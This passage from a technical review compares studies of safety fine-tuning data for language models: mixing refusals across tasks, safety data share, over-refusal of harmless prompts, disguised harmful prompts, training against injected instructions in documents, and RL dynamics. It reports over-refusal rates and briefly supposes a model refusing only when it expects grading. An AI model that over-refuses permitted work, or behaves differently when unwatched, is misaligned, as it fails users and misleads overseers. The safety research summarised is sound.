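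More refusals did not always help. Llama2-7B processed 30% of the documents after mixed training with 500 refusals and 58% after training with 2,000. The paper reports one figure for each setting, so part of the difference could be variation between training runs, but the results of single-task training also got worse beyond 500 refusals.

### Choosing one good task instead

A developer could also look for the one task whose refusals transfer best. Fu and colleagues recommend summarising because, they argue, models are most likely to process harmful documents when summarising, and protecting the most exposed task protects the rest. Their transfer results below are again percentages of harmful documents processed, each averaged over the four tasks that the model did not train on.

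| Refusals for | Llama2-7B, 500 refusals | Llama2-7B, 2,000 refusals | Llama1-7B, 500 refusals | Llama1-7B, 2,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 38.0 | 46.3 | 57.5 | 22.0 |
| Sentiment analysis | 54.8 | 58.3 | 41.8 | 56.8 |
| Translation | 54.3 | 64.3 | 36.3 | 34.0 |
| Case conversion | 59.5 | 65.3 | 49.3 | 41.3 |
| Next sentence | 62.3 | 59.0 | 34.5 | 33.5 |

The results for Llama2-7B support the recommendation at every size from 100 refusals upwards. Those for Llama1-7B support it only at 2,000, and with 500 refusals, summarising transferred worst of the five tasks. The best task to train on therefore seems to depend on the model and the amount of data, so a developer would have to measure it each time. Mixing tasks avoids having to choose one. With 500 refusals, mixing also brought Llama2-7B's rate on case conversion, a difficult task, below 38.0%, which was the average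 rate on the other four tasks after training on summarising refusals.

### The effect on harmless documents

Mixing tasks had little effect on Llama2-7B's willingness to summarise harmless documents. With 500 refusals in the training data, the model summarised 93% of these documents after training on summarising alone and 87% after mixed training. A difference of six documents in 100 could easily be chance, although mixed training also gave the lower figure with 1,000 and 2,000 refusals. On news articles, which came from outside the collections used for safety data, the figures were 97% and 96%.

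Llama1-7B did much worse. With 500 refusals, mixing cut the share of harmless news articles it summarised from 82% to 29%. The mix contained only 100 summarising refusals, and after training on 100 summarising refusals alone, the model still summarised 99% of the articles. The refusals for the other four tasks must therefore have spread to harmless summarising, just as they spread to harmful case conversion. Llama1-7B did generalise, but partly by learning to refuse to process documents.

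The training data may have encouraged this error. The harmless examples were general instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, not harmless documents paired with the same five tasks. A model could therefore fit most of the data by refusing whenever one of these tasks came with a long document. Llama2-7B mostly avoided this error with the same data, so the data alone doesn't explain it. Llama2-7B had also written the refusals that both models trained on, so it was training on text it was already likely to produce, which may have reduced the side effects.

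### Four tasks with newer models

Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues compared text-only and four-task safety data on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama3.1-8B in *Multitask Mayhem* (2024), which appeared at the COLING conference as *Multitask-Bench* (2025). They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmless examples of one task: summarising scientific papers, writing code, translating French into English, or classifying the sentiment of financial news. They then repeated the training with safety data equal to 20% of the harmless data. This safety data was either all ordinary text requests or drawn from a new collection of 2,020 harmful prompts covering text generation, code, translation and classification.

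The tests used 205 harmful prompts, with about 50 for each of the four tasks. GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators on 92 to 97% of responses. These are the attack success rates (ASR) for Llama3.1-8B in percent:

| Fine-tuned on | Safety data | Text | Code | Translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0 | 39.2 | 29.4 | 80.4 |
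| Code | None | 4 | 90.2 | 100 | 90.9 |
| Code | Text only | 0 | 60 | 74 | 67.3 |
| Code | Four tasks | 0 | 14 | 0 | 18 |
| Translation | None | 0 | 25.5 | 98 | 91 |
| Translation | Text only | 0 | 2 | 98 | 52.7 |
| Translation | Four tasks | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Text-only safety data gave some protection in other tasks, but four-task data gave much more. The hardest case was translation after fine-tuning on translation, where text-only refusals left the ASR at 98% and the four-task data lowered it only to 35%. After fine-tuning on classification, classification was likewise the only task whose ASR stayed above zero, at 16.4%. A task seems hardest to protect when the model has just been fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples of it.

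Text-only safety data was almost enough when Llama3.1-8B had been fine-tuned on summarising. It cut the ASR from 43.1% to 2% for translation and from 69.1% to 9.1% for classification. With four-task data, the rates were 0% and 2%. Refusals of text requests can therefore transfer to translation, but they don't when the same training run teaches the model to translate whatever it receives.

The other two models show a similar advantage for four-task data. The next table shows each model's ASR averaged over its four fine-tuned versions.

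| Model | Harmful prompts | No safety data | Text only | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Code | 18.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Translation | 92.9 | 52.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Classification | 63.4 | 12.5 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Code | 7.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Translation | 8.7 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Classification | 42.5 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Code | 46.6 | 18.0 | 3.5 |
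| Llama3.1-8B | Translation | 77.4 | 52.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Classification | 84.6 | 42.7 | 9.1 |

These raw rates are more reliable than the paper's percentage changes, which use different bases. The paper reports a rise from 12% to 48% for GPT-4o-mini as 75%, and a rise from 39.2% to 90.2% for Llama3.1-8B as 130%.

### Is the comparison fair?

The comparison is less controlled than the one in *Cross-Task Defense*, because the two sets of safety data differ in more than the number of tasks. The text-only examples came from one existing collection. Jan and colleagues assembled the four-task set from several collections, generated some of the prompts with models that have no safety training, and balanced the set across eight kinds of harm. Better coverage of those harms could explain part of the improvement.

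The amount of safety data may differ too. The text-only runs used 200 examples, and the four-task runs probably used the same number, since both are labelled 20%. But the paper also describes including 20% of its own safety data, which would be about 400 examples. Even doubling the data seems unlikely to explain the drop from 74% to 0% on translation, but it could matter for smaller gaps.

Each task had only about 50 test prompts, so one prompt changes a result by about 2 points. Some of the translation rates for Llama3.1-8B are impossible with the 49 prompts listed, which suggests that the test set varied slightly between runs. In three trials of one version of GPT-4o-mini, the ASR over all 205 prompts ranged from 14.6% to 18.5%. The large gaps between text-only and four-task data are well above this 3.9-point spread, but the one-point gaps on code for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are below it.

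The experiment also provides little evidence about dilution. Any dilution should appear in text generation, where the four-task set has fewer examples than the text-only set. However, the ASR for text generation was already between 0% and 4% without any safety data, so having fewer examples could make little difference. Fu and colleagues' case conversion results are better evidence because refusal there was weak to begin with.

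Another limit is that the safety data and the test cover the same four tasks, and some of the prompts share a form, such as asking the model to choose between numbered options. The low rates show that refusal improves in the tasks the safety data covers, but not that a model trained on four tasks has learned a rule it would apply in a fifth. To test that, researchers would have to leave one task out of a varied mixture and compare the result on that task with the result of training on a single task. Fu and colleagues measured transfer to tasks left out of training, but only after single-task training.

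### Harmless prompts in the same four tasks

Safety data covering four tasks caused little over-refusal in most fine-tuned versions. Llama3.1-8B still answered at least 95% of harmless prompts in every task Jan and colleagues fine-tuned it on. GPT-4o-mini's answer rate was at most 4 points lower than after fine-tuning on harmless data alone. But Gemini 1.5 Flash's rate fell by about 12 points on both summarising and translation, to roughly 83% on each.

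These prompts came from the same sources as the harmless training data, so they are easier than prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as those in XSTest. The baseline also used no safety data, rather than text-only safety data, so the comparison measures the combined effect of adding refusals and spreading them across tasks, not the effect of spreading alone.

In a separate run, Jan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on all four tasks at once with a smaller amount of the four-task safety data, labelled 5%. The ASR was 0% on text, 10% on code, 8% on translation and 25.5% on classification. The model answered every harmless prompt in three of the tasks but only 78% of the harmless translation prompts. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, it answered 93% of the translations and 82% of the general-knowledge questions that stood in for classification. Jan and colleagues give no results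 for this model without safety data, so something other than the safety data may explain some of the unanswered prompts.

### Should a model refuse to translate abuse?

Many of the translation prompts ask the model to translate abusive French messages into English. If a developer wants the model to refuse these, cutting the attack success rate from 98% to 35% is a large improvement. But a later rule in OpenAI's Model Spec permits translating text that the user supplies, and under that rule the same change would mostly be over-refusal. GPT-4o-mini translated 91.8% of the harmful prompts before any fine-tuning, and much of that would be correct behaviour under the same rule.

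The same doubt applies to *Cross-Task Defense*. The clearest evidence for mixing comes from the task of correcting capitals, but a model that does this to a break-in manual gives the user almost nothing new. Refusing to summarise the manual is easier to justify, because a summary can make a long manual easier to use.

The code results don't depend on this dispute, because the code prompts include requests to write ransomware, which a model should refuse under either policy. Text-only safety data left the code ASR of the code-tuned Llama3.1-8B at 60%, and four-task data lowered it to 14%. This is a good reason to include code in the safety data, whatever the developer's policy on translation. The classification prompts are mixed. One asks whether men or women are always too sensitive, so any choice endorses a stereotype, and the model makes that judgement itself instead of passing on the user's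 text.

### Safety data in the form of the user's task

Safety data can change form while keeping its content. In *Do as I Do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) studied companies that let customers fine-tune their models. They showed a language model some of the customer's training prompts and had it rewrite existing safety examples in the same format and style. For example, if the customer's data consists of questions with two possible answers, the safety examples do too.

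Eiras and colleagues' experiment avoids one weakness of Jan and colleagues' comparison, since the rewritten and ordinary versions start from the same safety data. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B Chat on 16,113 questions about everyday physical tasks, whose prompts they had altered in three ways that tend to weaken refusal, applying each to a third of the data. The first two columns of results give the attack success rate (ASR) on two sets of harmful prompts.

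| Training data | Harmful instructions, ASR (%) | Harmful questions, ASR (%) | Accuracy on the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.0 | 19.0 | 74.9 |
| Task data only | 7.5 | 54.0 | 74.3 |
| Task data and ordinary safety data | 27.9 | 54.0 | 77.6 |
| Task data and rewritten safety data | 0.0 | 4.0 | 76.0 |

Ordinary safety data did not help on harmful questions and coincided with a higher ASR on harmful instructions. The rewritten data, which used all three formats, lowered both rates to the original model's levels or below. This approach spreads safety data over prompt formats rather than task types, and it helped because the formats matched those in the rest of the model's training data.

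Eiras and colleagues tested the three alterations separately on GPT-3.5. Without safety data, the ASR ranged from 28.3% to 56.0%. When ordinary safety data made up 10% of the mixture, the ASR fell to between 0% and 23.9%, and the same share of rewritten data lowered it to 0% in all three cases. For Llama2-7B, 1% of rewritten data was usually enough to bring the ASR below 5%. The other kinds of safety data left it above 40% for at least one alteration, even when they made up half the mixture.

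On 50 harmless XSTest prompts, models trained with rewritten safety data generally refused more often than models trained with the other kinds of safety data. All the fine-tuned models refused less often than the original Llama2-7B Chat, which refused 78% of the prompts.

Eiras and colleagues found no need for safety data when the task data was unaltered. Fine-tuning on the ordinary version of each of their datasets left the ASR on harmful instructions at 0%. Jan and colleagues found that ordinary code examples sharply raised Llama3.1-8B's ASR in code, translation and classification. The two results need not conflict, because the ASR for direct text requests never exceeded 4% in Jan and colleagues' experiment. Both experiments suggest that tests made up only of direct requests can miss damage in other tasks.

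### Why the harmless examples matter

Much of this evidence fits an explanation based on the balance of refusals and harmless examples within each prompt form. For a form $f$ with $n_f$ refusals and $m_f$ harmless examples, the refusal share is

$$r_f = \frac{n_f}{n_f + m_f}$$

When $r_f$ is 0 or 1, the form alone predicts whether the training data contains an answer or a refusal, so the model can fit the data without using the content of the request. It needs to use the content only when the same form appears with both answers and refusals.

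When Llama3.1-8B was fine-tuned on translation with text-only safety data, $r_f$ for translation was 0 out of 1,000 examples, and the ASR stayed at 98%. With four-task data, the ASR was 35%. If the 200 examples were divided equally, about 50 would have been translation refusals, for an $r_f$ of about 5%. The visual grounding experiment failed similarly when its training data contained many ordinary grounding examples and no grounding refusals. *Cross-Task Defense* had the opposite imbalance. Almost every document attached to one of its tasks led to a refusal, so $r_f$ was close to 1, and Llama1-7B began refusing harmless documents.

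Refusal depends on more than the balance. GPT-4o-mini's ASR for translation fell from 91.8% to 57.1% after fine-tuning on translation with text-only safety data, even though $r_f$ was 0. Llama2-7B kept summarising harmless documents although $r_f$ was close to 1. Both models had learned something about refusal before these experiments, and that earlier training must also affect what they learn from new examples.

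If the explanation is broadly right, spreading refusals helps most in tasks where the model is also learning to be helpful. Every task with refusals should also include harmless examples, or the model may learn to refuse the task itself. In the computer-use experiment, the agent likewise completed more ordinary tasks when its training included examples of continuing safely as well as refusals.

### Variety in reinforcement learning

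All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from the scores its own responses receive, so task variety could have a different effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL.

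A simplified calculation shows how such a pressure works. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability of response $a$, $R(a)$ its reward and $\bar{R}$ the average reward. Let $s(a)$ be 1 if the response has a certain trait and 0 if it does not, so the average of $s$ is the trait's frequency $T$. Suppose that each update raises the probability of responses with above-average reward:

$$\pi'(a) = \pi(a)\,\bigl[1 + \eta\,(R(a) - \bar{R})\bigr]$$

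Multiplying by $s(a)$ and adding up over all responses gives the change in the trait's frequency:

$$\Delta T = \eta \,\mathrm{Cov}(s, R)$$

A trait therefore spreads when it correlates with reward, even if nobody intended to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula of this type from evolutionary biology, to small language models. In an experiment with artificially assigned traits, the equation closely matched how the traits rose and fell. A trait that none of the available responses displayed could not spread, however closely it was tied to reward.

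Suppose a fixed number of training steps is split evenly among $k$ tasks, and refusing harmful requests earns the same reward in each. A narrow strategy, such as refusing harmful translations, is rewarded in only $1/k$ of the steps. A broad strategy of refusing harmful requests in any task is rewarded in all of them, so it is reinforced $k$ times as fast. If all the training is on translation, the two strategies earn the same reward, so nothing favours the broad one. On this argument, spreading the data over more tasks favours a general rule because each narrow rule is reinforced less often.

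However, the general rule that emerges may not be the one the developer wants. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse RL makes a model more likely to seek reward for its own sake. In the toy model, reward-seeking comes to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is diverse enough. A model could learn to refuse whenever it expects the grader to reward refusal, but behave differently when it believes no one is grading it. If the reward covers only harmful prompts, refusing everything also works in every task, so harmless prompts matter as much in RL as in supervised fine-tuning.

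Apollo Research has tested its framework on several RL pipelines and models, but those tests concern how traits spread in general and do not by themselves show that varied training produces broader refusal. A direct test would use RL to train copies of one model with the same number of safety prompts and the same amount of computation, using one task for some copies and several for others. It would then measure how often each copy refuses harmful and harmless prompts in a task absent from all the copies' safety training, both when the prompt suggests that someone is grading the response and when it does not.

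## How much safety data is enough, and what does more cost?

Developers also have to choose how many safety examples to use and how many other examples to mix in, because too much safety data can cause over-refusal or a safety tax.

### A few hundred examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on these mixtures and found similar patterns in all three. Without safety data, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. Harmfulness ratings from a separate model fell with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, about 2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture, were enough to lower them substantially.

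When 2,000 safety examples made up 9.1% of its fine-tuning data, LLaMA 7B responded too cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, which include questions about killing weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the data contained too few harmless prompts like these.

The wording of the prompts mattered as well as their number. The safety examples were originally questions, such as how to break into a house. The researchers rewrote them as instructions to write a guide. Models trained on the original questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions.

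### Larger mixtures and harder tests

In a larger experiment, reported in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples in the mixture and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. Meta scored the six resulting models with one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. As safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the most unsafe responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. Meta suggests that helpfulness held steady because the mixture already had plenty of helpfulness data.

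Over-refusal increased, but mainly on difficult prompts. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. It refused a much larger share of 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. An average helpfulness score can therefore stay flat while the model gets worse at borderline requests.

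*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, 262,000 safety examples that include both direct and disguised harmful requests. The paper fine-tuned Llama2 7B on 150,000 general examples mixed with different amounts of this data. It scored each model by averaging how often it refused harmful prompts and how often it answered harmless ones. Adding 2,000 safety examples improved the score a lot, but raising it above 95% took up to 60,000.

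That is far more than the 500 to 1,000 examples that Bianchi and colleagues recommend, but their tests contained only direct requests. Test difficulty made a similar difference in *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026). After fine-tuning on 256 safety examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, but with 21% on average across four harder test sets.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to reach comparable safety. Meta also found it harder to balance unsafe answers against false refusals in the smaller model. Most published experiments use models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they may overstate the share larger models need.

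| Experiment | Safety examples | Other examples | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 100 to 2,000 | 20,000 | 0.5% to 9.1% |
| *Llama 2* | about 1,000 to 100,000 | about 900,000 | 0.1% to 10% |
| *WILDTEAMING at Scale* | 2,000 to 60,000 | 150,000 | 1.3% to 28.6% |
| Kim and Kim | 256 to 2,048 | 1,024 | 20% to 66.7% |

Each of these experiments increased the safety data while keeping the amount of other data fixed. The number of safety examples and their share of the data therefore rose together, so the results cannot separate their effects.

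### Does the count or the share matter?

Suppose a developer includes the same 500 safety examples in two training mixtures, one with 10,000 examples in total and the other with 100,000. Safety examples make up 5% of the first mixture and 0.5% of the second. In one pass over either mixture, the model trains on every safety example once. But with 100 examples in each training step, a step in the first mixture has about five safety examples on average, while about 61% of the steps in the second have none.

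The first-order rule for interference shows when this difference matters. Let $n$ be the number of safety examples and $m$ the number of other examples. Let $g_s$ and $g_h$ be the average gradients for safety and helpfulness, $B$ the number of examples in each step and $\eta$ the learning rate. If the gradients stayed constant, the changes in the safety loss over one pass would add up to

$$\Delta L_s \approx -\frac{\eta}{B}\left(n\,\lVert g_s \rVert^2 + m\; g_h \cdot g_s\right)$$

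If the gradients are perpendicular, the second term is zero and only the count matters, so the 500 examples do equally well in both mixtures. Now suppose the gradients conflict slightly, with $\lVert g_s \rVert^2 = 1$ and $g_h \cdot g_s = -0.01$. In the smaller mixture, the bracket is $500 - 95 = 405$, so the safety loss falls. In the larger one, it is $500 - 995 = -495$, so the safety loss rises. With these numbers, safety examples have to make up about 1% of any mixture just to cancel the damage from the other data.

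Keeping the share at 5% in the larger mixture would take 5,000 safety examples. The bracket would then be $5{,}000 - 950 = 4{,}050$, ten times its value in the smaller mixture. The gain in real training would be less than tenfold, because the safety gradient shrinks as the model learns to refuse, so later examples have less effect.

The length of training also matters. If both runs stop after 100 steps, the first model has trained on all 500 safety examples and the second on only about 50. Readers therefore need the number of steps as well as the safety share to work out how much safety data each model trained on.

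In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) built a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters and gave it a separate round of safety training, with some general data mixed in. When they increased the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data, the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6% and over-refusal nearly doubled. This early test had only 34 harmless prompts, so each one changed the over-refusal rate by about 3 points.

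They then varied the general share alone, from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal did not fall steadily as the share rose, and the curve had a marked bend at 40% to 50%, which they took as the best range. A safety share of half or more suits a short corrective round of training but would be extreme in a mixture that also has to teach the model its ordinary tasks.

### Stock refusals and reasons

The content of safety examples can change how much helpfulness a model loses as more are added. Kim and Kim split refusals into a stock statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, and the reason for refusing. They fine-tuned four pretrained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on the statement alone, the reason alone or both. The table shows the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered, so higher is better.

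| Safety examples | Safety share | Statement only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20% | 48 | 71 | 39 |
| 512 | 33% | 32 | 75 | 37 |
| 1,024 | 50% | 24 | 71 | 36 |
| 2,048 | 67% | 16 | 70 | 35 |

All these versions complied with at most 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, so 256 examples were enough for nearly all the possible gain on that test. Adding more stock refusals mostly taught the model to refuse harmless prompts, while adding more examples with only a reason had almost no effect on over-refusal.

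Kim and Kim argue that a fixed refusal statement encourages a model to connect alarming words with refusal. A reason varies with the request, especially if it names the action that would cause harm. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts after training on reasons that named the action, and 66% after training on reasons that referred only to "such a request".

Training on reasons alone has drawbacks. With 256 examples, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 6% of a second set of harmful requests, compared with 2% after training on full refusals. Increasing the number of examples from 256 to 2,048 also caused some over-refusal in the other models. The share of harmless prompts answered fell from 75% to 68% for Mistral-7B and from 65% to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B.

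### When safety data makes a model less safe

Adding safety data can even raise the attack success rate (ASR). Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three chat models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, translation and code. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples, using two public datasets called BeaverTails and Aegis. These are the average ASRs in percent:

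| Model | Task data only | Random BeaverTails | Random Aegis | Selected BeaverTails | Selected Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.2 | 59.2 | 7.5 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1 | 50.1 | 13.8 | 12.3 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8 | 88.3 | 37.8 | 62.4 | 30.0 |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe, while the same number from Aegis made them safer, probably because of the quality of the responses. For example, one BeaverTails question is about slipping an insect into someone's food, and the response in the dataset goes along with the idea. Llama3-8B refused that question before fine-tuning, so training on the example would have weakened its refusal.

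The selected examples come from a method that compares the dataset's response with the model's own. Zhang and colleagues averaged the model's activations at each layer $\ell$ over 100 refusals, giving $C_r^\ell$, and over 100 harmful answers, giving $C_c^\ell$. For a prompt and response $d$ with activation $h^\ell(d)$, the refusal score is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left[\cos\bigl(h^\ell(d), C_r^\ell\bigr) - \cos\bigl(h^\ell(d), C_c^\ell\bigr)\right]$$

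where $L$ is the number of layers. They ranked examples by $R(d^{\text{safe}}) - R(d^{\text{orig}})$, in which $d^{\text{safe}}$ contains the dataset's response and $d^{\text{orig}}$ the model's own. An example ranks highly if the dataset refuses a request that the model would answer.

Part of the improvement comes from removing bad examples. Another method keeps only refusals of harmful prompts and balances them across kinds of harm. With BeaverTails, it gave Llama3-8B an average ASR of 27.9%, which is much better than random sampling but worse than adding no safety data. The exact gain from ranking is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 17.2% instead of 13.7% for the selected BeaverTails examples.

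Zhang and colleagues then varied the safety share while fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 1%, or about 72 safety examples beside 7,168 mathematics problems, randomly selected BeaverTails data raised Llama3-8B's ASR from 31.0% to 67.7%, while randomly selected Aegis data lowered it to 5.4%. Larger shares of BeaverTails made safety worse. A small share of Aegis data cut the ASR sharply, but larger shares sometimes raised it again. When safety improved, over-refusal on XSTest generally rose too.

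They suggest that the reversal with Aegis occurs because its examples cover only some kinds of harm, so a model that sees too many of them overfits to those kinds and fails to learn a broader rule. The experiment did not test this explanation. A direct test would add the same number of examples from a wider range of harms and check whether the ASR still rises. Fu and colleagues saw a similar reversal on another dataset, where Llama2-7B processed more harmful documents after training on 2,000 refusals than on 500.

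The learning rate also affects how much repair is needed. Raising it tenfold damaged safety considerably more in all three models and on most tasks, although it usually improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think this may explain why Eiras and colleagues found no damage from ordinary task data, since they used models with stronger initial safety and lower learning rates.

### Does safety data damage other skills?

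In most of these experiments, adding safety data reduced general performance little or not at all. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, ChatGPT rated LLaMA 7B's answers better than those of an older OpenAI model 30.2% of the time without safety data and 33.0% with 2,000 safety examples, a difference within the margin of error. LLaMA 7B's scores on three question-answering tests changed by less than one point.

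The full WildJailbreak mixture in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* was much larger, with 200,000 safety examples and 300,000 general ones. Llama2 7B's score on one test of general helpfulness fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, and its score on another rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10. A safety share of 40% therefore did little harm to general ability when there was also plenty of general data.

In *DataRx*, adding 1% of safety data usually changed task accuracy by less than 2 points. Mistral-7B lost more on mathematics, where its accuracy fell from 54.4% to 50.3% with random BeaverTails data and to 52.2% with random Aegis data. A loss of that size may matter to someone fine-tuning a model for mathematics, but over-refusal was usually the bigger problem in these experiments. Standard ability tests would not reveal over-refusal because they contain few prompts that look dangerous.

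### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

To limit over-refusal, developers add training examples that pair harmless prompts resembling harmful ones with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse prompts just because they look harmful.

WildJailbreak contains direct and disguised prompts, with harmful and harmless versions of each. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* left out parts of this data to see what each part contributed. All the versions of Llama2 7B below were also trained on 300,000 general examples. The figures are percentages.

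| Safety data | ASR, disguised harmful prompts | Disguised harmless prompts refused | Direct harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2 | 54.4 | 10.0 |
| Direct prompts only | 57.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| All four kinds | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

Adding the harmless prompts cut refusal of disguised harmless requests from 54.4% to 1.6%, while the attack success rate rose by only 1.5 points. The 300,000 general examples had not prevented these refusals because few looked like disguised harmful requests. Every disguised prompt in the harmful-only data was paired with a refusal, regardless of how much of the whole mixture was safety data. This supports the earlier explanation that the balance within each form of prompt matters.

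Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, found a smaller benefit and a larger cost. They generated 64 responses to each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts and measured how often each prompt produced a harmful answer. They kept the prompts that did so only some of the time, then fine-tuned one version of the model on the hardest half and another on a random half, pairing the prompts with the model's own safe responses. They also trained versions that alternated each harmful prompt with a disguised harmless one. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct as percentages, and its two middle columns come from different test sets.

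| Training data | ASR | Disguised harmless refused, set 1 | Disguised harmless refused, set 2 | Plain harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 4.5 |
| Hard | 2.1 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 32.0 |
| Random | 3.1 | 78.6 | 74.3 | 35.7 |
| Hard, mixed 1:1 | 5.1 | 49.0 | 51.2 | 14.3 |
| Random, mixed 1:1 | 7.9 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 16.7 |

Mixing raised the attack success rate by 3.0 points with hard prompts and 4.8 with random ones, but it lowered refusal of disguised harmless prompts from 74–84% to 30–51%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern, and its refusal of these prompts fell from 90–94% to 52–72%. Choosing harder prompts made the mixed models safer but also made them refuse more disguised harmless prompts.

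This experiment comes closer than most to separating the effect of the number of refusals from the effect of their share of the training data. The pure and mixed versions trained on the same 1,194 or so harmful prompts in the same order, so the number of refusals stayed fixed while their share fell from 100% to 50%, and the ASR still rose. But the mixed versions also trained for twice as many steps, and Gupta and colleagues did not try mixing in ordinary harmless prompts, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of share.

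The mixed models still refused many more harmless requests than the original model, although half of their disguised training prompts were harmless. Llama2 7B refused only 1.6% after training on WildJailbreak, which has the same 1:1 balance, but it had 50,000 disguised harmless examples and no earlier safety training. A balanced ratio may not be enough when there are few harmless examples and the model already refuses too much.

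*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also found the best balance with equal numbers, using 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples designed to prevent over-refusal. It tested 1,000, 1,200 or 1,400 safety examples with between 600 and 1,400 of the other kind. This narrow search supports a ratio near 1:1 for this dataset, but a mixture with much more general data could need a different one.

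### Training on only one kind of instruction

One-sided data causes similar problems when a model reads emails, documents or tool results. These may contain useful instructions, such as formatting rules, as well as harmful ones planted to divert the model from the user's task. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identify, Classify, Act*, trained Qwen3-4B to follow the useful instructions and reject the harmful ones. They began with supervised fine-tuning and continued with reinforcement learning, using a judge model that decides whether the response $y$ follows each instruction $e$. Its verdict $J(y, e)$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Leaving out a small term for correct formatting, the reward is

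$$R(y) = \sum_{e\ \text{useful}} J(y, e) - \lambda \sum_{e\ \text{harmful}} J(y, e)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for following a harmful instruction. If the training data contains only harmful instructions, the first sum is empty and ignoring every instruction earns the highest reward. If it contains only useful ones, following every instruction does.

Shi and colleagues compared four kinds of training data. The last two columns come from AgentDojo, a separate test in which agents use tools while reading untrusted text. All figures are percentages.

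| Training data | Harmful instructions rejected | Useful instructions followed | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 67.2 | 72.5 | 42.1 | 4.8 |
| Harmful only | 92.8 | 74.8 | 40.2 | 0.5 |
| Useful only | 65.8 | 94.6 | 44.4 | 4.9 |
| Both, in separate documents | 82.6 | 84.2 | 47.1 | 0.4 |
| Both, in the same document | 91.2 | 89.5 | 46.8 | 0.4 |

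Training on only one kind of instruction, harmful or useful, improved the matching behaviour and did little for the other. After harmful-only training, the rate at which the model followed useful instructions rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.8%, so the paper overstates the effect when it describes this training as destroying the model's willingness to follow them. Harmful-only training did miss a larger gain, since training on both kinds in the same document raised the rate to 89.5% and the model still rejected almost as many harmful instructions.

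On the researchers' own test, which resembles their training data, putting both kinds of instruction in the same document gave better results than keeping them apart. The two arrangements performed almost identically on AgentDojo, so the clearest benefit there came from having both kinds in the training data at all.

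## Do safety and helpfulness gradients oppose each other?

Experiments on data mixtures compare finished models, so they can show that safety training reduced a model's general ability without showing why. Interference is one possible cause. Researchers look for it directly by computing the gradients of a safety loss and a helpfulness loss at the same point in training and checking whether they conflict.

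### What a measurement of conflict depends on

Whether safety and helpfulness gradients appear to oppose each other depends on which losses researchers compare. A safety loss may cover only refusals or also include helpful answers to harmless prompts that look dangerous, and a helpfulness loss may come from mathematics, multiple-choice questions or chat. The result also depends on the checkpoint, because a model that already refuses reliably has a small safety gradient, and on which parameters are included, because opposition in one layer can cancel agreement in another.

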